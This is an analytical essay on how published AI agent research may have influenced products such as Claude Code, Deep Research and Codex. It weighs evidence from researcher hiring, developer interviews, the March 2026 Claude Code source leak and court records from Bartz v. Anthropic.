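| Name in Chinese | 姚顺雨 | 姚顺宇 |
| First degree | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University |
| Doctorate | Princeton, computer science | Stanford, theoretical physics |
| First AI company | OpenAI, June 2024 to September 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Next employer | Tencent | Google DeepMind |

The physicist Yao has the same English name as ReAct's author. His homepage lists agentic coding and tool use first among his main contributions at Anthropic, and he says this research went into Claude 3.7. Someone who matched on the English name alone would wrongly conclude that ReAct's author had gone to Anthropic and trained Claude to use tools, and would mistake this for a clear case of a published agent method entering a closed product.

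The name is ambiguous in bibliographies too. dblp, a large computer science bibliography, has a page titled *Shunyu Yao 0005*, which shows that it distinguishes at least five people called Shunyu Yao. A separate dblp page, *Shunyu Yao*, collects papers that haven't yet been assigned to anyone. One of these lists a John Yang as an author. ReAct's Yao often writes with a John Yang, so the paper is probably his, though John Yang isn't a rare name either.

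Automatic records can also miss a person's best-known work. One author database has an entry named *Shunyu Yao* that shows the affiliations of ReAct's author but lists only four papers. Two of those are versions of the same paper, and none is ReAct.

Homepages go out of date. Shunyu Yao, ReAct's author, is listed as a PhD student on his Princeton page and as working at OpenAI on his personal page, which was last updated in August 2024. Caixin Global (2026) reported in January that Tencent had made him its chief AI scientist. A physicist who has worked at Anthropic is also named Shunyu Yao. The safest way to tell them apart is to check details that two people with the same name are unlikely to share, such as a doctoral supervisor or exact employment dates. The physicist's CV (*Shunyu Yao CV*) gives the months of his posts at Anthropic and the title of his thesis, which was on quantum chaos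 and quantum gravity.

### What a new hire can bring

A paper mostly reports what worked. Its author also remembers which settings mattered, which experiments failed and what they wanted to try next.

Some of this know-how may never reach a paper. The physicist Yao (2025) left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and then wrote in *My infant year as an AI researcher* that he didn't want his knowledge "biased by a specific lab", especially because "core-research do not write paper anymore". If he is right, hiring is one of the few ways a company can learn how its rivals train their models. Outsiders can't see what he took with him. He says his reasons for leaving mostly involved internal information he couldn't disclose. The same duty of confidence should limit what he tells Google, though he will still remember which approaches failed.

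In *Language Agents*, a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, ReAct co-author Yao said he first tried his idea on text adventure games, where it didn't work very well. It worked once he switched to simpler or more practical tasks during an internship at Google. A company that employs someone with this experience can ask them which tasks are too hard before spending weeks on those tasks.

A hire can also bring a research agenda. Yao's undated *Research Statement* predicts that language agents will come into wide use within a few years and sets out research directions for them. But it links to OpenAI's post on ChatGPT plugins and to Microsoft's Copilot, so companies were already working on products of this kind when he wrote it. His agenda may have appealed to OpenAI because it matched plans the company already had.

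### Noah Shinn and Karthik Narasimhan

In Reflexion, a 2023 method, an agent that fails at a task writes down what went wrong and uses these notes when it tries again. Noah Shinn, the first author, was a second-year undergraduate when he posted the preprint. According to Yao, OpenAI and Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, both asked Shinn if he wanted to join, and he chose Sierra.

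If Yao remembers correctly, someone at OpenAI had noticed the preprint and thought well of it. The attempt to recruit Shinn is better evidence that OpenAI knew the work than a citation would be, because a company has little reason to recruit an undergraduate out of courtesy. It doesn't show that OpenAI built anything from Reflexion. Still, counting only completed moves would link the paper to Sierra and miss the connection to OpenAI. The account is second-hand, but Yao was well placed to know, since he had worked with Shinn on the paper and was at OpenAI by the time of the interview.

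Knowledge also moves out of the labs. Karthik Narasimhan, who supervised Yao's doctorate at Princeton and co-wrote ReAct, had earlier been a visiting scientist at OpenAI and was the second author of the paper on GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Yao retells a story in which OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever urged Narasimhan to stay because they had "just solved the language". Narasimhan wasn't fully convinced and left for Princeton. Yao joined him there in 2019 and suggested returning to Narasimhan's earlier research on text games, this time with language models.

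The leader of the Princeton group had helped build OpenAI's first GPT model, so some of the knowledge in the group's papers on agents may have come from OpenAI. Even if OpenAI later took ideas from those papers, this complicates any claim that Princeton sped up OpenAI. The share that came from OpenAI could be small, because OpenAI had published the GPT-1 paper and GPT-2 was already out, so the group could have tried language models on text games even if none of its members had worked at OpenAI.

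### Hiring for work already under way

A company may hire a researcher because it has already decided to pursue their subject. In that case, the product might have gained the same features without the hire.

In their notes to the Yao interview, Latent Space's hosts took OpenAI's hiring of Yao and Noam Brown as a sign that it was interested in models that reason with tools and explore several lines of thought. Brown was known for poker programs that searched ahead before acting, and OpenAI later announced o1, which did better with more time to think. His move doesn't show whether he brought that idea to OpenAI or OpenAI hired him because it was already working on it.

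A company also doesn't need to hire a paper's author to use the paper's ideas. Jason Wei was first author on Google's 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which showed that models solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps. He later joined OpenAI, but anyone there could have read the paper before he arrived. Eric Zelikman, who had worked on training models on their own successful reasoning, went to xAI. OpenAI could read his papers too, so his move is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI used them.

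Researchers also move for their own reasons. Willison notes in *Career Update* that Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because of frustration over publishing his research. The physicist Yao attributed about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic to its public statements about China. An outsider cannot infer from either reason what the new employer was building.

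### Comparing a firm before and after it hires

Economists have found a partial way to separate the effect of a hire from the interest that led to it. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied 3,976 patents, with application dates from 1981 to 1990, whose inventors later moved to another firm. They paired each patent with one from the same technology class and application year whose inventor had not changed firms. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent. If the firm was simply becoming more interested in the subject, its citations to both patents should rise, so they measured the difference:

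effect of hiring = (R after − R before) − (C after − C before)

R is the hiring firm's citation rate for the recruit's patents, and C is its rate for the comparison patents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R rises from 3 to 9 after the move and C rises from 2 to 4. Comparing only the rates after the move would put the effect at 5. The formula gives 4 because it also subtracts the difference of 1 from before the move, when the firm already cited the recruit's patents more often.

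The real data had this pattern too, as we would expect if firms recruit people whose work already interests them. But after allowing for it, Singh and Agrawal found that hiring an inventor was associated with a rise of about 202% in the firm's use of that inventor's earlier patents. In the journal version (Singh and Agrawal, 2011), the rise is 219%. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

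The recruits accounted for almost half of the increase by building on their own earlier inventions. Colleagues who hadn't collaborated with them accounted for only about a third. Hiring someone doesn't automatically spread their knowledge through a company, and in this sample the recruits' role stayed important for years.

Singh and Agrawal say their method doesn't fully establish cause. A firm might start a project and hire a specialist for it in the same year, then cite the specialist's patents more because of the project. They also had to infer each move from patents filed at different firms, sometimes up to four years apart. The problem is worse for a closed agent product, which has no public citations to count before and after a hire.

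### Following AI researchers through their papers

Other studies follow AI researchers specifically. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) reconstructed careers from the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. For each year, they assigned each researcher the institution listed on most of that person's papers, and they kept only researchers they could observe for at least five years. Of these 60,701 researchers, 4,751 (about 8%) had moved from academia to industry.

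In their model, with other characteristics held constant, academics who had recently published on deep learning moved at a rate about 19% higher than those who had not, and academics at the top of the yearly citation ranking moved at a rate about 78% higher than those at the bottom. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) likewise finds that young, highly cited scholars are the most likely to leave. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cites a 2025 model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

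Companies therefore tend to hire people who wrote prominent papers, whether or not they use those papers in a product. Moves to industry are also very common. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs entering industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022. If a paper has three doctoral students among its authors, and each independently has a 70% chance of entering industry, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Finding an agent paper's author at some AI company is therefore informative only when the match is to a particular company, team and period.

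The career studies also miss many of the moves that matter most here. Jurowetzki and colleagues used each researcher's most frequent affiliation in each year, partly to avoid counting internships and visiting posts. Their method would probably miss Yao's internship at Google, where ReAct began to work, and Narasimhan's stay at OpenAI. A professor who joined a company and stopped publishing wouldn't count as having moved.

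*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) instead uses yearly employment records to follow 11,535 professors who changed institutions, but it leaves out anyone who left academia. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. They measured how these departures affected innovation and start-ups linked to those universities, and suggested that later research study the effect on the hiring companies.

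Secrecy also makes it hard to interpret changes in researchers' work after a move. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that the novelty and impact of researchers' work tend to fall once they enter industry. They may become less inventive, but they may also be putting their best ideas into products and publishing the rest.

### What contributor lists add

If AI companies resemble the firms in the patent study, much of the knowledge a recruit brings will stay with the recruit and a few close colleagues, so it would matter which team the person joined. A company's list of contributors can show that someone worked on a particular product, which a job announcement usually doesn't. But the list may not describe what they did, as with the one in OpenAI's plugins post.

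Author lists can mislead in a similar way. The Reflexion conference paper lists six authors, with Yao last, where a senior researcher who directed the project often appears. Yao says that the work was "mostly" Shinn's and that his own role was closer to advising. He joined after the preprint was out, to help turn it into a conference paper. Someone relying on the author list might conclude that Reflexion's inventor joined OpenAI in 2024, when Yao was an adviser who knew the method well.

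Personal pages can be more specific than a plain list of names. The physicist Yao says that his research on the numerics and basic algorithms of reinforcement learning went into the Claude 4 family. But this is his own brief account of his importance to a project that many people worked on, and Schneier's essay argues that teams, rather than individuals, do the most consequential scientific work. Yao also doesn't say on his page which published methods, if any, his team started from.

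A contributor list would also miss help from someone who never joined the lab. If Shinn, who went to Sierra, had explained Reflexion to OpenAI's staff while they were trying to recruit him, his name would still not have appeared on any OpenAI product's contributor list.

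## What do developers say in interviews and documentation about their sources?

In interviews, the people who worked on a product can explain why they chose a design and what they tried before it, which a contributor list doesn't show. In several detailed interviews and talks about their agents, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly credit internal experiments, earlier products and users, and hardly ever name a research paper.

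| Product or feature | Origin that its developers give |
|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | Internal success with models that reason |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Two earlier OpenAI products; an analysis of users' prompts |
| Computer use in ChatGPT agent | World of Bits, a research project from 2017 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Informal experiments; an internal tool called Clide |
| Code search in Claude Code | An internal comparison with an earlier design |
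| Sub-agents in Claude Code | A colleague; a Reddit thread |
| Hooks in Claude Code | Requests from users |
| Shell in Claude Code | Trial and error |

### Deep Research and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a host asked what had inspired it. Josh Tobin, one of the two product leads, said its origin was "before my time". The other, Isa Fulford, said that about a year earlier OpenAI had been having success training models to reason about maths and science. Her team thought similar training might work for tasks that need a lot of online research, and she and a colleague, Yash Patil, built a demo.

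Neither of them mentioned WebGPT, OpenAI's own 2021 web-browsing model. Fulford may have thought it too old or too obvious to bring up, or she may have been describing how her own project began. If a team can leave out its own company's earlier web agent, its not mentioning a university paper is very weak evidence that the paper had no influence.

Tobin also described a failure at his previous company, where he had built agents as a graph of steps. A language model made some decisions, but people fixed the overall order. This worked for prototypes but broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. OpenAI instead trained the Deep Research model on whole browsing tasks and let it work out its own strategy. Tobin had rejoined OpenAI only about six months before the interview and chose a project that already existed, so his experience explains why he likes the design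 but not how OpenAI arrived at it.

Tobin discussed the same shift on another podcast in May 2025. The show notes for TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) link to several OpenAI product pages but to no paper on agents. These links are even weaker evidence about his sources than his own silence, because he may not have chosen them.

ChatGPT agent combined Deep Research with Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types on websites. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, said a colleague had analysed people's requests to Operator and found that many called for research first, such as investigating a trip before booking it. Users of Deep Research wanted it to read sources behind paywalls, which Operator could do. Edward Sun, another team member, said the team trained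 the combined agent with the same reinforcement learning technique used for o1.

Much later in the conversation, the host Sonya Huang brought up World of Bits, a 2017 project in which researchers at OpenAI and Stanford trained agents to use websites with a mouse and keyboard. Chu replied that his project had "a very long lineage" going back to about then, and that the code name for its computer-use part was "World of Bits 2". The code name is strong evidence that the team knew the earlier research and saw itself as continuing it. But Chu mentioned it only because Huang knew the history. Someone who heard only the first half of the interview would have attributed the whole agent to product planning and user prompts.

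OpenAI took part in World of Bits, so, as with WebGPT, it didn't need the published paper to learn about the work. Chu's explanation of the eight-year gap is more useful for estimating acceleration. He thought the main change was the scale of training, which he guessed had grown roughly 100,000 times. If he is right, OpenAI had the idea long before it could make it work. Another paper proposing the idea in 2021 would then have saved it little time, but one showing how to train such an agent with much less computing power could have saved it years.

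### How Claude Code's builders tell its story

Boris Cherny built the first version of Claude Code. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, recorded in 2025, he says there was "no master plan". He was experimenting with Anthropic's public API and made a terminal program that reacted to the music he was playing. After he let it run commands and write code, he began using it every day, and his colleagues soon did too.

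Cherny gave a fuller account later that year in Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*. He again said the product was "not intentional at all", but this time described an internal predecessor called Clide, a slow research tool that had to index code before it could start. When he joined Anthropic, a colleague rejected his first code change because he had written it by hand. Cherny tried Clide on the same task, was amazed it worked, and later thought of making his terminal program "a little bit like Clide".

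The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Claude Code can have been unplanned and still have had a direct ancestor. Finding out whether a paper influenced Claude Code therefore also means asking where Clide's design came from. Cherny may not know, since Clide already existed when he arrived.

Cherny has told the story often. When the journalist Casey Newton recited a version to him, including the music, Cherny replied, "All of these things are true." He agrees that the terminal design was an accident in another interview, according to an unofficial transcript posted by Versolexis. These retellings all depend on one person's memory, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. Interviewers who have read the earlier versions also tend to ask for the same story again.

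Cherny and Cat Wu, the product manager, differ on how much a change to Claude Code's search improved its results. Early versions indexed the user's code so that the model could retrieve related passages. The team replaced the index with ordinary search commands, which Claude can run as many times as it needs. Cherny told Latent Space that the new method outperformed everything else "by a lot", although the team had judged this mostly by feel. Wu told Every that it reached "the same accuracy level" and put more emphasis on the difficulty of keeping an index current and secure. Both trace the design to an internal trial. If Wu is right, the change made Claude Code easier to deploy without making its searches more accurate.

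The Claude Code team knew the research on agent memory but apparently set it aside. Cherny says there was "so much literature" on the subject, along with many commercial products, and that the team wanted to draw inspiration from them. They ended up shipping a plain text file that Claude Code reads when it starts. The team's knowledge of the field and the presence of a memory feature in Claude Code therefore don't show that a particular paper supplied the design.

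Comparing interviews from different dates can show what a team knew before it added a feature. In the Latent Space interview, Cherny said that two rival coding agents, Roo Code and Cline, had separate planning modes, and that his team had considered one but preferred to let users ask for a plan in ordinary language. By the time he spoke to Every, Claude Code had a plan mode. The team therefore knew about its rivals' versions before it shipped its own. The idea may have come from those rivals, from user requests, or from both.

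Cherny gives two accounts of where sub-agents, which are extra copies of the model that work on part of a task, came from. He first credits his colleague Sid while listing who built each feature. Wu had just praised Cherny's product vision, so some of this credit is probably courtesy. Like a contributor list, it shows who built the feature but not where the idea came from. Later he says that a Reddit thread "inspired us", in which someone had set up sub-agents as a front-end developer, a back-end developer, a tester and so on. This is more informative, because he had no need to mention a stranger's Reddit post out of politeness.

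The idea may not have originated on Reddit. In 2023, researchers published ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents play different roles in a software company. The Reddit poster may have known about them or may have copied the structure of a real team. Cherny also doesn't say when the thread was posted. Claude Code could already start sub-agents when he spoke to Latent Space, so the thread may have influenced only a later version of the feature.

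The published idea Cherny invokes most directly is the "Bitter Lesson", from a 2019 essay of that title by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Cherny cites this as a reason to keep Claude Code simple. If the essay did influence him, it would mainly have affected what the team left out, so an outsider could not detect that influence by comparing papers with product features.

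### Trial and error, with a model in the room

Adam Wolff, the colleague who introduced Cherny to Clide, later joined the Claude Code team. *Engineering at AI Speed* (Wolff, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the team designed the way Claude runs shell commands. Wolff first gave Claude a persistent shell, a command-line session that stays open and runs one command at a time. The team then found that running several commands at once made the agent much faster, so he switched to opening a new shell for each command. But the new shells didn't load users' settings and shortcuts, and his colleagues objected within about a day. After three weeks of experiments, he settled on recording the user's settings once and replaying them before each command.

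Wolff says he found this design largely by trial and error. His account is convincing because each change responds to a specific failure, and an engineer working from a published design would have had less need to go through all those failures. He also says that he and Claude "couldn't think of another example" of the technique, but this is much weaker evidence that nobody had described it before.

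Claude's involvement also makes it harder to identify where a design came from. A language model is trained on research papers, among other text, and can suggest a published technique without citing it. Wolff says he usually starts a task by brainstorming with Claude, and that Claude wrote or helped to write about 90% of the code the team ships. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, now lands 65% of the team's product engineering changes. An engineer could therefore honestly say that a design came from experimentation when part of it came from a paper through the model, and even a complete list of the engineer's reading wouldn't show this.

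### Advice to customers and descriptions of products

Engineering posts and guides are more carefully written than interviews, but many of them don't describe the company's own products. Anthropic's post *The "think" tool* (2025) recommends giving a model a tool whose only function is to let it write down its reasoning partway through a task. Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and says the format of its sample definition comes from that benchmark. About two months later, Cherny told Latent Space that Claude Code didn't use the tool.

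*Building effective agents* (2024), another Anthropic post, is mainly advice based on work with dozens of customer teams. In one of its patterns, one model call drafts an answer and another criticises it, and they repeat this until the answer is good enough. This resembles several published methods, including Reflexion, but Anthropic doesn't name a paper as its source. A short passage describes how Anthropic's engineers, while building an agent for SWE-bench, noticed that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after changing folders, so they made the tool require full paths. That passage is evidence about a real system and the failure that prompted a design choice, while the rest of the post shows what Anthropic thought customers should do.

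OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) also draws on customers' experience, and it includes advice on dividing work among several agents. Sun said that using a single agent made more sense for ChatGPT agent. Customers often can't retrain the model they build on, whereas Sun's team could train a model to handle all the tasks itself, so advice that suits customers may not describe how OpenAI builds its own products.

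Google's whitepaper *Agents* (2024) cites much more research. It presents ReAct, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts prompting as ways to organise an agent's reasoning, and cites the papers. These citations show that people at Google knew the research, which is unsurprising since Google researchers co-wrote the papers on all three. They don't show that Google's finished products use these methods, because the whitepaper is written for developers building their own agents, many of them with Google's cloud tools.

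Two other documents come closer to describing working systems. Bolin's account of Codex, discussed earlier, explains how the agent loop runs but treats the loop as something every agent has. The sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. A missing credit may therefore mean that an idea was very influential.

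*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a system Anthropic built with its own agent software. One agent sets up a list of features and a progress file. Later agents read the file, work on one feature at a time and leave notes for the next. Anthropic says the design was inspired by what good software engineers do every day. That origin is plausible, like the habits of careful programmers in the Lathe example, and suggests that Anthropic could have reached the design without a paper. Anthropic's account doesn't show that Claude Code works this way by default.

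### Strawberry and STaR

On 12 July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a secret project called Strawberry to improve its models' reasoning. The report relied on an internal document and unnamed people. One of these people said Strawberry was similar to STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method that researchers at Stanford and Google published in 2022.

STaR starts with a model, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers keep the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, they show it the answer as a hint, ask it for reasoning that leads there, and then remove the hint. They train the model on everything they kept and repeat the process.

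Reuters reported that Strawberry was similar to STaR, but that does not establish that OpenAI built Strawberry from STaR. OpenAI had a similar method of its own. In February 2022, almost two months before the STaR preprint appeared, Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI posted *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. They had a model search for mathematical proofs, trained it on the ones that a computer could verify, and repeated the process, which they called expert iteration, a term from earlier research on game-playing systems. If Strawberry had grown out of that work, someone who knew STaR could still have described Strawberry as similar to it.

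Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider would report a resemblance to STaR with a probability of 0.8 if Strawberry came from STaR and 0.5 if it came from OpenAI's earlier work. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the report would raise a 50% belief that Strawberry came from STaR to about 62%. A more specific resemblance would be much stronger evidence. If the insider had said that Strawberry gave the model the answer as a hint and then deleted the hint, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.02. The ratio would then be 20, raising the same 50% belief to about 95%.

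Readers also couldn't tell how much the source knew. The source might have been an engineer on the project who had compared the two methods in detail, or someone who had sat through one presentation and was repeating another person's comparison. Noah Goodman, who co-wrote STaR, spoke to Reuters about the method, but he had no connection with OpenAI and didn't know about Strawberry, so his comments could explain STaR but not confirm its link to Strawberry.

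The Reuters report still has some value, because it was right about at least one of OpenAI's plans. It said that OpenAI planned to have its models browse the web with help from a "computer-using agent", and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, powered by a model with that name. But a source can describe a plan accurately without knowing which papers the people behind it had read. Anonymous testimony is weaker evidence than a named interview, mainly because outsiders can't judge what the speaker was in a position to know. Two anonymous reports may also come from the same person.

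### Which statements deserve more weight?

Named speakers also have limited knowledge, as Mark Chen did when he commented on DeepSeek's work. Tobin helpfully said that Deep Research began before he joined. Many people would instead have repeated what they had heard from colleagues and sounded just as confident.

Confidentiality affects which parts of a product developers discuss. Cherny told Latent Space that there was nothing very secret in Claude Code's source and that the "secret sauce" was all in the model, which may be why he could talk freely about search, memory and planning. The Deep Research team stressed the quality of its training data but gave little detail about how it produced that data. Interviews are therefore likely to reveal more about the harness than about training, even if research papers influenced training more.

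Marketing has a similar effect. When the hosts of the Deep Research interview pointed out that three companies had recently launched products with that name, Tobin attributed the quality of OpenAI's version to its data and its o-series models, which competitors couldn't simply copy. He may well be right, but his answer also promoted OpenAI's product.

Specific statements are usually more useful than general ones. Wu says the team built hooks for users' own scripts after people complained that Claude Code was waiting for permission while they were out getting coffee. They wanted it to message them on Slack. Wu identifies the problem, the request and the resulting feature. Wolff makes a more general statement in the description of his talk, saying that much of what makes Claude Code great comes from its users' feedback. That is probably true, but it also flatters an audience that includes many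 users.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, especially if outsiders can check them. Cherny had no promotional reason to say that Claude Code didn't use a tool his company was recommending, and anyone with the code could have checked the claim. Wolff admits that he moved saved conversations into SQLite, a widely used database, partly because of its reputation and his good experience with databases at a previous employer. Some users then couldn't start Claude Code. He removed the database after just over two weeks and blames some of the trouble on his "poor due diligence". Users complained in a public GitHub issue, so parts of his account can be checked. The admission isn't entirely against his interest, though, because the point of his talk is that AI makes mistakes like this quick to reverse.

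The SQLite design is also no longer in Claude Code, so an outsider studying the current version might never learn that Anthropic tried it. Interviews are one of the few places where engineers describe the alternatives they tried and dropped, and any estimate of acceleration has to account for those alternatives.

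## What do leaked code and court records add?

Interviews depend on what engineers remember and are willing to discuss. Leaks and lawsuits sometimes expose what a company's staff wrote for each other, including things the company would not have published. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* quotes a 2024 planning document about Anthropic's project to buy books, cut them up and scan them for training: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

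The lawsuit that revealed this document also shows how an account can change when outsiders will read it. Anthropic asked to seal parts of an internal write-up on book data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), an employee had doubted that there was "anything actionable here", but later swore otherwise. The judge gave the sworn statement little weight and denied the request.

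Leaked code and court records are still incomplete. What leaks is a matter of accident, and lawyers choose what to show a court, usually for reasons unrelated to where a design came from. Staff also aren't always candid with each other. Someone proposing a project may exaggerate its prospects, and people at large companies may write guardedly because they know a court may one day read their messages.

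### The Claude Code exposure

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made the source code of Claude Code's harness public. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that a routine update included an internal debugging file, and that this was the second such leak in just over a year. The file was a source map, which links the compressed code a company ships to the original files its programmers wrote. According to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the 59.8 MB file, and others soon copied the code on GitHub.

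The exposed code had about 512,000 lines in almost 2,000 files, according to *SDAD* (2026), a paper on developing software with agents. It did not include Claude's weights or training data. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so the program that users install doesn't need them.

Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulated copy of this code and found that Claude Code defers loading some of its tools, which saves space in the model's context. All eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, search a user's code with methods such as ordinary text search and file-name matching, and none uses vector embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage). Barbaste and colleagues describe Claude Code's sub-agent design as "recursive composition", which means roughly that an agent can start further agents built from the same parts.

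The evidence on memory is weaker. *SDAD* describes persistent background agents, notably one called Kairos, and a process called Auto Dream that consolidates memories, but it relies on press reports of the code for this. Axios says the leak exposed unreleased features, so finding a feature in the code doesn't show that customers could use it. *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, suggests that most of the unreleased features were final, but this was an impression of Anthropic's plans, formed by going through half a million lines of code with Claude's help in a few hours on the day they appeared.

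### What code can settle

Code is the best evidence that a product uses an idea, at least in its harness. It can also show that a harness doesn't use an idea, which is much harder to learn from documentation or interviews. If nobody can find an embedding search in a harness's source, the harness almost certainly doesn't have one.

The exposed code also fits Cherny's account of replacing an index with ordinary search commands. But the index, like the abandoned SQLite design, is missing from the code, so someone who didn't know about the interviews might conclude that published work on embedding search had no influence on Claude Code.

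Code seldom shows where an idea came from, because different origins can lead to similar code. Generative Agents, a 2023 paper from Stanford and Google, described a simulation in which characters periodically condensed their memories into more general conclusions. Auto Dream, for example, may owe something to that paper. But the name Auto Dream suggests another possible source, the much older idea that sleep helps people consolidate memories. An engineer could also have noticed that saved notes were piling up and needed tidying.

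A code comment that names a paper would be much better evidence. Engineers write comments for the next person to edit the file, so they have little reason to cite a paper out of courtesy. But such comments are becoming less reliable because Claude writes much of Claude Code. A model asked to explain a function may name a paper that describes something similar, even if no one on the team had read it.

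Version history could help tell these cases apart. It records each change, its date and its author, usually with a short explanation. A reference to the paper is more likely to identify the source if it was in the first version of the feature than if someone added it a year later. A source map contains the files only as they stood when the company built that release, so the leak gave outsiders the finished design but not its history.

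The leak also makes similarities between Claude Code and later products harder to interpret, because any competitor's engineers could have read the source since March 2026. A similarity may come from the leak, from Anthropic's public documentation, or from a paper that influenced both products.

### Harnesses published on purpose

OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their coding harnesses, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so outsiders can study them without relying on leaked code. The table compares them with Claude Code, using design features that Barbaste and colleagues identify.

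| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders can read it | Leaked snapshot | Public repository | Public repository |
| Language | TypeScript | Rust | TypeScript |
| Notable design features | Deferred loading of tools; recursive sub-agents | Memory that the agent maintains between sessions; tool calls run as code | Context condensed with the help of a graph |
| Public version history | No | Yes | Yes |

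Codex's way of running tool calls resembles a published idea quite closely. In the 2024 CodeAct paper, researchers proposed that an agent should act by writing executable code instead of issuing separate, structured tool calls, so that one short program can call several tools and pass results between them. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex can run tool calls as code in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Anyone can read this part of Codex, so there is little doubt that it uses the general idea.

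It is much less certain that the idea came from CodeAct. OpenAI had given ChatGPT a code interpreter in March 2023, about a year before the CodeAct paper, so its engineers already had experience with models that act by writing code. They could have extended that work, read the paper, or copied another product. Codex's public history includes the change that introduced the feature, so an outsider can read what its author wrote about it. A mention of CodeAct there would be strong evidence that the idea came from the paper, but the source would remain uncertain if the author described only a customer's problem.

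A deliberately published repository can reveal less than an internal one. Companies can develop a feature internally and publish it as one large change, which removes the drafts and most of the discussion. Engineers also know that rivals and journalists can read what they write in a public repository. But published code is easier to use as evidence. Anyone can check what Barbaste and colleagues say about Codex against OpenAI's own copy, while checking what they say about Claude Code requires a copy that Anthropic has tried to remove from the internet.

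### How internal documents reach the public through court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Most of these documents stay private, but the parties attach some to their court filings as exhibits, which the public can read unless a judge seals them.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* has produced many such exhibits. A group of authors sued Anthropic for training models on their books and downloading pirated copies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The case brought out documents about buying, scanning and valuing books because those were the issues in dispute. A document about how Anthropic designed an agent loop would not have helped either side much.

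In the January 2026 order, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided which parts of the documents filed with the court could be hidden from the public. A party that wants to hide part of a filing closely related to the case must give "compelling reasons", and a risk to trade secrets can count as one. The judge often refused to hide old information, such as market-share ambitions from 2023, and general remarks, such as a statement that maths and science books improve coding. She was more willing to hide exact figures and technical details, including most of a table that broke down the first Claude model's training data.

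These rules favor disclosing goals and general strategy over methods. One exhibit was an internal Anthropic ablation study of book data. The judge released some of the text but let Anthropic keep the graphs secret, so outsiders can learn that Anthropic measured the gain from book data but not everything it found.

Another exhibit, on removing duplicate data, comes closer to recording where ideas came from. Anthropic wanted to hide a passage of lessons from earlier research. The judge refused, partly because the passage also included what the document calls "tips from rivals", so the lessons were probably not very secret. This is good evidence that Anthropic's staff recorded what they learned from competitors, but it concerns training data rather than agents. In the order, the judge also doesn't name the rivals or say whether the tips came from papers, conversations or new employees.

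### Anthropic's 2021 research roadmap

In October 2026, press accounts described an Anthropic document that is much more directly relevant to agents. Leiphone's *5 年前的机密文档被泄露* ("Confidential document from five years ago leaked") says a copyright lawsuit exposed the company's *Concise Research Roadmap*. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote the three- or four-page document. Leiphone places it 16 months before ChatGPT, in July 2021, when Anthropic was about six months old.

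According to Leiphone, the roadmap proposed a conversational assistant that could create, edit and explain software, find bugs and eventually work at the level of a human colleague. It also listed reinforcement learning for tool use as a research direction. Early tasks included retrieving information and debugging a program by printing intermediate values. Anthropic wanted to find out whether training a model through interaction with tools would use computing power more efficiently than training it on examples.

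In the comments, Tom Brown, another founder, thought that browsing a code repository would be a simple and valuable place to start. Others debated whether to aim for the best coding assistant or first demonstrate that a model could use tools. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, favored demonstrating tool use in the short term and building the best assistant in the long term. Sam McCandlish asked how Anthropic could safely deploy tools that didn't run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

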